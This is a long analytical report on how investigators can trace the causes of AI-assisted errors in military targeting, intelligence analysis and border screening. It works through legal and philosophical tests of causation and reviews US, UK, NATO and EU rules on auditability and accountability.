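# Tracing the cause of AI errors in national-security decisions

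## AI in national-security decisions and the request for an explanation

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to sort, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. Armed forces use such systems to choose targets, intelligence agencies to sift documents and intercepted messages, and border authorities to pick out travellers for a closer look. When such a decision turns out wrong, somebody will want to know why. Finding out what caused a failure after it has happened is called post-hoc diagnosis. It is hard here because the decision depends partly on a model whose rules nobody wrote down, and partly on the judgment of people who had little time and whose material is mostly secret.

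### From a sensor to a strike

The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented case that includes most of the stages a recommendation passes through. A satellite image reveals concealed vehicles at a site, an intercept picks up enemy commanders talking, and civilians nearby post on social media about unusual military movement. AI models combine these sources into a ranked list of targets. Each entry gives a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm that a strike would do to civilians and civilian buildings.

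A targeting analyst picks a target and asks the system for ways to strike it. The system pairs the available aircraft or missiles with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the target vehicles are about to move and asks again, this time only for weapons already in the area. The new option has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer (in the United States, a Judge Advocate General officer) weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians before the commander decides whether to authorise the strike.

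Databases, like sensors, belong at the start of this chain. An entry in a list of known enemy installations may be years old when the software loads it, yet it appears on the same map as this morning's imagery. This matters for diagnosis because people late in the chain see little of what came before. A mislabelled vehicle, a mistranslated phone call and an out-of-date database entry would all reach the commander as plausible lines in a ranked list.

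Unlike software that only recommends, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once a person has switched it on. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They exclude the guidance of a missile in its last stage of flight and the control of drone swarms to focus on cases where a person uses the output to make a decision.

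How much the line protects human judgment is disputed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a ranked list frames the choice before anyone looks at it. Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's main targeting platform, says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which relays a Reuters report. Both claims can be true of the same strike, in which case an investigator needs explanations of both the software's output and the human approval.

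### How the models produce an output

An image classifier assigns a picture, or part of one, to a category. The computer stores the picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each dot. The classifier multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule to the sums, commonly replacing any below zero with zero, and passes the results to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score for each category. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The share of category k is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all the categories, where s is the score. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "military truck", "civilian truck" and "empty ground" become shares of roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

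It is safe to read the 67 per cent as the chance that the object is a military truck only if somebody has tested the classifier on similar images and found such scores right about two times in three. The test images must be similar because, as Probasco and colleagues warn, modern AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from those of their training, and operators cannot always see it happening. In their example, a model trained on Houston to spot flooded buildings from above would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The formula also has to divide the full 100 per cent among the categories on its list, so the classifier will label a combine harvester as some kind of truck or as empty ground.

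A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model breaks the user's question and any accompanying documents into tokens, converts these into numbers, and uses many layers of arithmetic to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a one-page summary. This procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts. Developers can add searches and checks, and good training makes true statements more likely, but the same process can produce a true or a false sentence about a ship's cargo, and the false one reads just as well.

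With an ordinary program, an investigator can find and dispute the line of source code behind an error, such as "if a ship has switched off its transponder for six hours, flag it". Nobody wrote such a line in a trained model. Training starts from more or less random weights, compares the model's output with the desired output over a vast number of examples, and each time shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of numbers, billions of them in a large language model, without names or comments. Each output depends on a great many weights, which also affect many unrelated outputs. Someone with the whole file and the original inputs can recompute a wrong answer step by step, but this shows only the arithmetic that produced it.

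### Targeting, intelligence and the border

Targeting has left the most public evidence, because of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to a June US court filing seen by AFP and described in L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*, US forces hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours with the help of the Pentagon's targeting platform, or about one every three minutes. Government lawyers offered the figure to defend a data centre's gas turbines against an environmental lawsuit, so they had a reason to make the software sound indispensable. The rate also does not show how much time was spent on each target, since many people can review targets at once and planners may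 have prepared some before the war. But it gives an idea of how many separate decisions an investigator would have to tell apart afterwards.

The platform is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to sort drone footage by machine. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. In a talk reported by Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that it also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates a course of action, including the line of attack and the munition. Users can have it list targets by type, rank them by importance and, after an attack, review the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Stanley counted it an advantage that one tool had replaced "eight or nine";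 by September he was putting the number at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That convenience may make errors harder to diagnose, because an analyst with several separate systems can notice that two of them disagree, while a single fused display may resolve the disagreement without showing it.

It is harder to establish which language models run inside Maven. Anthropic's Claude became part of it in late 2024. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude's military role as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Futurism's *Killer Claude* cites the Washington Post's sources, who said that Maven with Claude in it supplied coordinates and ranked targets. It is unclear from this account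 whether Claude or another component did this.

The Pentagon then broke with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Stanley stated under oath in the June court filing that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was already in use within Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", and he spoke of Maven users working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His account seems to conflict with a BBC report of 5 October, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had still been using it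 a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon announced the same day that it had stopped. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". As of late November 2026, officials have named ChatGPT and Grok as models in Maven and say Claude is no longer used there, but the date of its removal is in doubt. Anyone investigating a strike from August 2026 would first have to establish that date to know whether Claude could have been involved.

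The clearest recent example in intelligence analysis is a near miss that Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, citing unnamed sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on a Chinese ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, then sent out the report, which wrongly described the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* recounts that aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board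 when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

Border screening affects far more people, though usually less severely. US Customs and Border Protection compares photographs of arriving travellers with passport and visa photographs it already holds, and checks travellers' records against watchlists. A face-matching model turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. If they are close enough to pass a chosen threshold, the software reports a match and an officer takes over. Suppose a million travellers pass a camera linked to a watchlist, five of them are on it, and the model wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. Even if it flags all five, it will also raise about 100 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in twenty will be right, so an officer who treats every match as probably correct will be wrong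 nearly every time, despite the model's low error rate.

The list itself can also be wrong. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), a federal judge found that an FBI agent had put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. Software that correctly matched her name to the list would still have flagged her by mistake.

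### Five questions after a failure

"Why did this happen?" can stand for several questions, and different people ask them.

| Question | Who usually presses it | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Commander, victim | A dated sequence of who saw, approved and did what, and whether an AI system took part at all |
| Why did the system give this output? | Engineer | The inputs, the model version, and whatever in the computation or the training led to the error |
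| Why did people act on it? | Commander, legislator | What each person saw, how long they had and what they could have checked |
| Who was at fault? | Court | A person's or organisation's conduct, measured against a duty |
| Who must answer for it? | Legislator, victim | A person or body that owes an account, a remedy or a reform |

In the case of the Chinese ship, the public knows roughly what happened, but not why the chatbot gave its answer or even whether it was a commercial or government product. It is easier to guess why people acted on the report. It reached them in the usual format, and readers of a standard report assume that an analyst has vouched for it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, may describe the analyst, but it fits the officers less well if they did not know that a machine had been involved. After the missile strike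 on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, it was unclear for months whether AI had played any role at all, as Klare wrote in May.

The answers are partly independent of one another. A court could fault an analyst for sending out an unchecked claim even if the court knew nothing about the chatbot's computation. An engineer could trace the error to one misleading document among the inputs without being able to say whether the analyst should have caught it. Answerability doesn't always require fault, either. A commander may have to account for a failure in which she did nothing wrong, and a state may compensate a family without naming a culprit.

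Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement in which AI helped to generate the target. Legislators would then know whom to summon, but engineers would be no closer to finding the cause of an error, and the designated officer might be blamed for one that nobody in that position could have seen. Meanwhile, in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered the transfer of oversight of the Maven software to the Pentagon's AI office, which has since changed its name on President Trump's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the office to share more with the public, as it did under its old name.

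The people who ask for an explanation also use it for different purposes. An engineer wants to know whether the error will recur and what to change. A commander has to decide whether to keep using the system, perhaps the same night, and cannot wait for the engineer to finish. A court needs evidence that meets a standard of proof, while a legislator can act on a pattern across many cases without proving any single one. The people harmed have reason to ask all five questions but usually have the least access to the records. Ibrahim needed a trial to get a finding that an agent had filled in a form incorrectly, and it came nine years after police stopped her at San Francisco airport.

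## What counts as the cause of a wrong decision

The error in Rahinah Ibrahim's case came from a single form. When a decision made with an AI decision-support system goes wrong, several factors usually had to coincide, and an investigator needs a way to tell which of them were causes. That depends on what exactly went wrong.

### Kinds of error

An output is false if it misdescribes the world, as when a system labels a clinic as a barracks. That label may also be a poor reading of the evidence, for instance if the imagery showed ambulances queuing at the door. But the label is reasonable, though false, if every available source pointed to a barracks. A careful human analyst would then have made the same mistake, and the flaw is probably in the sources. A correct output can also do harm if someone misuses it. A system may rightly report that a building contains a military headquarters, and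 an officer may treat the report as clearance to strike although nobody has checked who lives on the upper floors.

An essay on the law and policy site Just Security imagines a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. Applied to an airliner, the rule would put a correct speed and a false threat label on the same screen. The essay nevertheless rejects the idea of machine error. It argues that unless software has been hacked or has malfunctioned, it produces what its code and training determine, so only the people who act on its output can be wrong.

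This is hard to dispute as a point about responsibility, since armed forces accept that machines are not legally responsible. It is less convincing as a point about truth. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a freezing room obeys the laws of physics, but its reading is still false. An investigator needs a word for false output like this, and "error" works as long as nobody takes it to mean the software is to blame.

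### The but-for test

A hypothetical system scores how likely a building is to be military and recommends it as a target if the score is 0.80 or higher. It uses a label in a targeting database, satellite imagery and intercepted radio signals. The building was once a barracks and became a clinic three years ago, but the database still lists it as a barracks. The imagery shows a walled compound with trucks. The signals come from army-type radios, which the clinic's ambulance crews bought second-hand. With all three inputs, the system gives a score of 0.92 and recommends the building. An engineer then gets other scores by rerunning the system with inputs left out.

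| Inputs available | Score | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | No |
| Database label | 0.60 | No |
| Imagery | 0.20 | No |
| Signals | 0.30 | No |
| Label and imagery | 0.65 | No |
| Label and signals | 0.90 | Yes |
| Imagery and signals | 0.35 | No |
| All three | 0.92 | Yes |

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Without the label the score drops to 0.35, and without the signals it drops to 0.65. Either change blocks the recommendation, so the label and the signals are both but-for causes. Without the imagery the score is still 0.90, so the imagery is not a but-for cause, even if everyone who saw it thought it supported the recommendation.

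These verdicts do not measure how much each input contributed to the recommendation. The label alone adds 0.50 to the starting score and the signals alone add 0.20, but together they add 0.80 because each adds more when the other is present. Engineers often measure each input's contribution with Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs.

Whether an input counts as a cause also depends on how narrowly one describes the outcome. The imagery is a but-for cause of the score being 0.92 instead of 0.90. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, recommends describing the harm this narrowly, by where, when and how it happened. According to the encyclopedia entry, this approach seems to make everything a cause of everything else if taken far enough. In a system with a threshold, explaining the recommendation usually makes more sense than explaining the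 exact score, since people act on the recommendation.

Anyone who removes a factor must also decide what to put in its place. The table gives the scores with the label left blank, and a corrected label of "clinic" might have lowered the score further. It can also be hard to prove what would have happened without the factor. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a sailor drowns after someone has destroyed the tug's life preserver, and a court has to guess whether the crew would have thrown it in time and far enough. With software, an engineer who has the same model and the same inputs can run an experiment instead of guessing. But nobody can rerun the commander's decision, so we can only guess whether she would have struck the building without a recommendation.

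### When two factors each suffice

Suppose a second database, kept by a mapping agency, has the same stale label as the targeting database. The system treats the building as labelled if either database lists it as a barracks. If the engineer deletes either entry alone, the score stays at 0.92 because the other database still supplies the label. Neither label is then a but-for cause. The signals are still a but-for cause, so an investigator who relied on this test alone would rule out both faulty records and identify only the accurate record of radio traffic as a cause.

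Philosophers and lawyers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one factor was enough to produce it, so no single one was necessary. Courts faced such cases long before computers. If two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment, then by the but-for test neither fire caused the destruction, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Judges have found that conclusion absurd.

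One repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. The targeting label is a cause because it and the signals together are enough for a recommendation, while the signals alone are not. The mapping label is a cause by the same reasoning. The imagery is not, because any set that is enough with it is also enough without it.

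### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Two computer scientists have worked out a more exact treatment. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, represent a situation by variables and by equations that give the value of each variable from the others. The equations also determine what would happen if somebody stepped in and changed a value. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the building example needs only two:

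- label = max(targeting entry, mapping entry)
- recommendation = min(label, signals)

The imagery is left out because the table shows that it never affects whether the system recommends the building. The model takes some background facts as given, such as how the entries got into the databases. These are the exogenous variables, and their actual values form the context. The endogenous variables are the ones the equations explain.

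The definition exists in an original, an updated and a modified version. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the modified one, which is also the simplest. In a causal model M with context u, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: there is a set W of endogenous variables, whose actual values are w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
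- AC3: X is minimal, so that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

X may be one variable or several. The sign ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, ← means "set to", and ¬ means "not". The definition requires that the supposed cause and the outcome both happened, and that changing the cause can make the outcome go away, if necessary while holding some other facts (W) as they were. The cause must also include nothing superfluous. For example, if dropping a cigarette started a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing is not its cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) notes that the but-for test is the special case in which W is empty.

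Under the modified definition, the signals in the two-database case are a cause by themselves. The two stale entries together are also a cause, because changing both blocks the recommendation and changing only one does not. Each entry is therefore part of a cause. Under the original and updated versions, each entry would be a cause by itself, because those versions allow one to test it while supposing that the other was not stale. Whether an entry is called a cause or part of a cause matters little since, as Halpern remarks, what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his modified version.

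The definition can identify a cause even when something else would otherwise have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Her throw is therefore a cause, and no comparable step makes Billy's throw one.

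Software can have the same structure. A system might read the targeting database first and open the mapping database only if it finds no entry there. In the actual case, it never opened the mapping database. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the targeting entry, the building has no label and gets no recommendation. The targeting entry is now a cause on its own, and the mapping entry is not part of one. If the mapping agency instead copies its labels from the targeting database, deleting the targeting entry also deletes the copy, so the original entry is an ordinary but-for cause.

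So the cause can differ depending on how the databases are connected, even when the two stale labels and the recommendation are the same. An investigator can only tell the arrangements apart with evidence that differs between them, such as a log of which database the system read. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) makes the same point about a shooting. To show that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and another's did not, a lawyer presents evidence such as the side on which the bullet entered.

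Holding facts fixed can also reveal a cause that an engineer would miss by changing one input and rerunning the whole system. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a loan decision in which changing the applicant's gender does not change the outcome, because it also changes the result of an intermediate check. When the check's result is held at its actual value, changing the gender does change the outcome, so gender was an actual cause.

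Causes are also harder to trace when several people make decisions in sequence, because each acts on what the previous one passed on. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with several agents who each see only part of the situation. It proposes that an agent's action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information in the imagined world as in the real one. Testing whether a commander's approval caused the strike on the clinic therefore means imagining that she saw the same screen but refused. Imagining that the screen showed a corrected label would instead test whether the label caused the strike.

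Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that this or any other definition of a cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) agrees that his modified definition improves on its predecessors but objects that he defends it mainly by its fit with intuitions about examples. Whether the definition is the right one matters less in an investigation than in philosophy, because its main practical value is that people who use it have to write down which factors they considered and how they think those factors were connected.

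### One error and a pattern of errors

Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event. A claim about a general tendency, such as "drowsy driving causes crashes", does not establish what caused a particular event, nor does the cause of one event establish a general tendency. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a golfer whose ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. Conversely, a system may have a known weakness that played no part in the error being investigated.

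Just Security describes press reports that systems used in Gaza counted regular changes of phone number, together with other indicators, as a sign that someone was a combatant. Civilians there often change numbers because they lose their phones or their service, so this indicator would explain a tendency to mislabel them. To explain why a system labelled a particular man a combatant, an investigator would have to find out whether he had changed his number and whether the system would still have labelled him one if he had not.

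Sometimes there is little to find beyond a known error rate. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time will make an average of 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the errors are independent, chance alone will usually produce between 36 and 64. Each wrong output still has causes in the Halpern–Pearl sense, since some change to the inputs would have altered it. But the inputs may not differ between the cases the system got wrong and those it got right. If 95 barracks and five clinics all produce identical inputs, a system that does the same arithmetic each time and labels every building a barracks will be wrong about the five clinics. Nothing inside the software explains why it was wrong about those buildings and right about the others, because they differ only in what they actually are.

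An investigator should be slow to accept an overall error rate as the explanation, because it can hide a pattern. If a system makes 50 errors across 1,000 buildings, for example, nine might be among 900 ordinary buildings and 41 among 100 that had recently changed use. The system would be right 99 per cent of the time on the ordinary buildings but only 59 per cent of the time on the converted ones, and the 41 errors would need their own explanation. Even if an error rate is unavoidable, it may still have been wrong to accept it for choosing targets. Just Security similarly criticises armed forces that advertise a 99.9 per cent success rate but cannot say how they apply the law in the remaining cases.

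We can also know what caused a rise in errors without knowing what caused any one of them. Suppose a software update raises the expected number of errors from 50 to 80 per 1,000 and corrects none of the old ones. The update is responsible for about 30 of the 80, but perhaps nobody can say which 30. For any single victim, the chance that the update caused the error is 30 in 80, or 37.5 per cent, which is too low for a court that requires causation to be more likely than not. According to the legal entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts sometimes handle such cases by asking whether the harm would have been as likely without the act.

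### Choosing among true causes

Even a perfect causal model leaves too many causes. According to the same entry, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity probably both count as causes of the Spanish Armada's defeat under the but-for test. By the same test, building the barracks was a cause of the clinic's bombing. In the version with one database, nearly everyone would name the stale label as the cause, but the accurate signals are just as much a but-for cause. So is the threshold, since the system would not have recommended the building if the threshold had been 0.95.

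The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain why only some of the conditions necessary for a harm count as causes for legal responsibility. According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, they held that courts separate causes from other conditions much as people do in ordinary life. Their main principles were abnormality and choice, meaning a person's free and deliberate act. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both in experimental psychology.

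If the cause is whatever was abnormal, the stale label is easy to identify as the cause, because radio signals near a building are routine and a label is not supposed to be three years out of date. But "normal" can mean what a rule allows as well as what usually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a university where administrators may take pens from the office and professors may not. An administrator and a professor each take a pen, and later the dean has none to sign an important paper. The professor seems a much better choice as the cause, though both did the same thing. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that people tend to single out whoever broke a norm but argues that this does not make causation itself a matter of norms.

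An engineer is more likely to choose a cause she can change. Correcting the label would protect only one building, while a rule that the system must ignore labels older than a year would protect others as well. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would have saved the clinic, but it would also have ruled out every real barracks with the same inputs. The threshold is therefore a cause of the error, but changing it would be a poor fix.

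Duty matters most when the supposed cause is a failure to act. Any officer could have telephoned the clinic, so each officer's failure to call was a but-for cause. The encyclopedia gives an everyday example in which a neighbour promises to water a plant but forgets, and the plant dies. Another neighbour, who promised nothing, did not water it either, but people blame the one who promised. In the building example, that neighbour corresponds to whoever had the job of reviewing the database entry.

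### Cause, fault and answerability

A person can cause a harm without being at fault. The operator who recorded the radio signals did nothing wrong, but the recording was a but-for cause of the recommendation. Now suppose that an analyst carelessly attached imagery of a different compound. He broke a duty and is at fault, but the score would still have been 0.90 without any imagery, so his carelessness did not cause the recommendation unless the wrong picture misled someone later. A person can also be answerable without being at fault or causing the harm. A commander who took over the unit the week after the strike may still have to explain it to a legislature.

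Law can depart far from a causal model. If the keepers of the two databases both neglected a duty to update them, either omission was enough to keep the stale label in the system. According to the legal entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law holds two people liable when the wrongful act of either would have sufficed for a harm, but mostly holds neither liable when the omission of either would have sufficed, even if both had a duty to act. Under that pattern, each keeper might escape liability because the other was also negligent. These rules come from tort and criminal law in one legal tradition, and a military inquiry need not follow them, but they are a reason to avoid inferring liability directly from a causal diagram.

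The same tradition sometimes treats a later person's act as breaking the causal chain, but usually only if the act was intentional or reckless, not merely negligent. A commander's careless approval of the strike would therefore not by itself break the chain back to the people who maintained the database. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a way to examine after the fact how far an autonomous agent's behaviour was directed at an outcome, to help determine responsibility for unintended harm. An agent can cause a harm and still score low on such a measure, because causation is separate from intention. Investigators can also establish every cause and still find nobody who meets the conditions for blame, which is known as a responsibility gap.

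### Whether explanations depend on who is asking

If people choose causes by what they find abnormal, changeable or blameworthy, an explanation may seem to reveal more about the person asking than about the failure. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a traffic accident that an engineer attributes to bad road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. All these answers are reasonable. After a strike, a contractor could likewise point to the commander's approval, while the commander points to the contractor's software.

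Halpern and Pearl accept that a factor may be a cause in one model and not a cause at all in a closely related one. They count this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model represents the situation better. They also hold that an explanation must add to what the asker already knows. Someone who knows that the label was stale may still want to hear about the radios, while the clinic's staff, who know about the radios, will ask about the label.

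Some answers are still wrong. The person who builds the model chooses the variables, but Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the world determines which equations among them are correct. Anyone who claims that the imagery caused the recommendation is wrong, whatever their interests, because the system would have recommended the building without it. An interested party can still try to win by leaving variables out. A model that omits the order in which the system reads the databases will treat the two stale labels alike, even if the system never read one of them. To check for this, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding variables to see whether the verdict stops changing. If it doesn't, a lawyer has good reason to attack the model.

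Whether a factor counts as the cause of a wrong decision can depend on what is considered abnormal. If half the entries in a database are out of date, an outdated entry is statistically ordinary but may still break a rule that requires yearly review. A statistician and an inspector could therefore agree on every equation in a causal model of the decision and still disagree about whether the outdated entry was the cause or just a background condition.

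## What law and policy require, and what secrecy withholds

An inspector can fault an outdated database entry only if a rule required somebody to review it. Few rules on military AI are that specific, and most are general commitments governments made to themselves. It matters to an investigator whether a rule requires a record of what happened, an explanation of the output, or an identifiable person responsible for the decision.

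### American policy and the laws of war

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be traceable, which roughly means that people can trace and examine a system's data, design and decisions. The department's wording focuses on how it builds a system. Methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable, and relevant staff should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. A contractor could satisfy this by thoroughly documenting how it trained and tested a model, even if nobody recorded what the model showed an analyst on a given occasion. Another principle makes personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but it does not specify which of them is accountable for a given output.

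The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, which creates a written record. Any AI in these weapons must be consistent with the 2020 principles. None of these requirements applies to software that only recommends targets for a person to approve.

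The law of armed conflict applies whatever technology is used. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them before a court. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of customary law, describes a broader duty for states to investigate all war crimes their own forces may have committed. US Defense Department Directive 2311.01, issued in 2020, requires units to report incidents when there is credible information about a possible violation of the law of war, and requires the department to investigate them.

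AI errors are likely to fall outside this duty. A commander who honestly and reasonably mistook a clinic for a barracks has not committed the war crime of attacking civilians, because that crime requires intent. She may still have broken the rule that attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. Whether she did depends on what she saw and what she could have checked, which an investigation would have to establish. An armed force that decides at the outset that a strike was an honest mistake may therefore never look for the cause. The duty also does not require explaining how software produced an output or publishing the findings.

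### Commitments in Britain, NATO and the European Union

The British Ministry of Defence published its own principles in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry is more candid about the limits of explanation, accepting that nobody can fully explain some machine-learning systems. But it insists on being able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally accountable, and it wants human responsibility for each system to be clearly established. A follow-up directive, JSP 936, issued in 2024, requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. A British investigator should therefore at least know whom to contact, although an officer who oversees AI across an organisation is not the person who approved a particular strike.

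NATO's 2021 principles are vaguer. Members agreed that AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent" and that "clear human responsibility" should apply. NATO left checking compliance partly to its members and set no penalty for violations.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules that would help an investigator. Companies must design high-risk systems to log events automatically, and people affected by certain decisions can ask what part the AI played. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, the same face-matching model may be outside the Act at an air base but covered at an airport, since the Act lists several uses in border control as high-risk. Even at the airport, other EU or national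 law can restrict the right to an explanation.

### The American statute for 2026 and the proposals for 2027

Two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, bear on tracing AI errors. Directive 3000.09 allows the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon when there is an urgent military need, and section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. Section 6602 concerns the development and use of AI by the intelligence agencies. Legislators can therefore learn that the Pentagon skipped a review, but neither section entitles a person harmed by a wrong output to an explanation.

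A House subcommittee has drafted something closer to a system for learning from errors. Section 1501 of its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from May 2026, would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. The definition of an incident covers cases where an AI system causes unintended harm and cases where it could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The false report about the Chinese ship would probably qualify as the second kind. An official would sort the reports by whether they need a response across the department, within one programme or locally. For the most serious group, the department would have to write a correction plan and confirm that the fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

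Somebody would have to form a view about causes before this duty applied. If a database still listed a clinic as a barracks, as in the earlier example, the unit could argue that the software had worked as designed and the error lay in the data, and might conclude that there was no AI incident to report. The programme would also give analysts timely access to relevant logs and model information, but section 1501 would not require anyone to create those logs. Congress would get an annual report with the number of incidents and the main trends. That report could reveal a pattern of errors, but a family could not use it to find out about a particular strike.

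Section 1513 would close the gap in Directive 3000.09. The secretary of defence would have a year to revise the directive and related policies to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force. The text specifically mentions target development and weaponeering, or matching weapons to targets. The new policies would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". The secretary would decide what is appropriate, so the section could produce strict rules on record-keeping or hardly any. The Pentagon would not have to suspend operations while it wrote the new policies.

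Both chambers also want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Section 1512 of the House draft aims to put new models on the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The Senate committee's bill would require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Rapid replacement makes a failure harder to reconstruct, because the model that produced an output may be gone by the time an investigation begins. Section 1512 offers a partial remedy by creating a registry of each system's version history. Such a registry might have shown when the Pentagon removed Claude, provided it covered the Maven targeting platform.

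Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the most demanding of the proposals. It would class AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that fuses intelligence or recommends targets, as "high-consequence". An official at under secretary level or above would have to confirm in writing that such an application met a list of requirements before the armed forces could use it in operations. The department would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of application, and would have to identify the accountable decision-makers and operators.

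Two clauses deal directly with finding out afterwards what went wrong. One of them, Section 3(c)(6), requires logging, auditability and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". Logs that an investigator cannot work from do not meet this standard, however much data the system stored. The clause does not specify what a log must contain or how long it must be kept, and the whole list applies only "as appropriate to the application".

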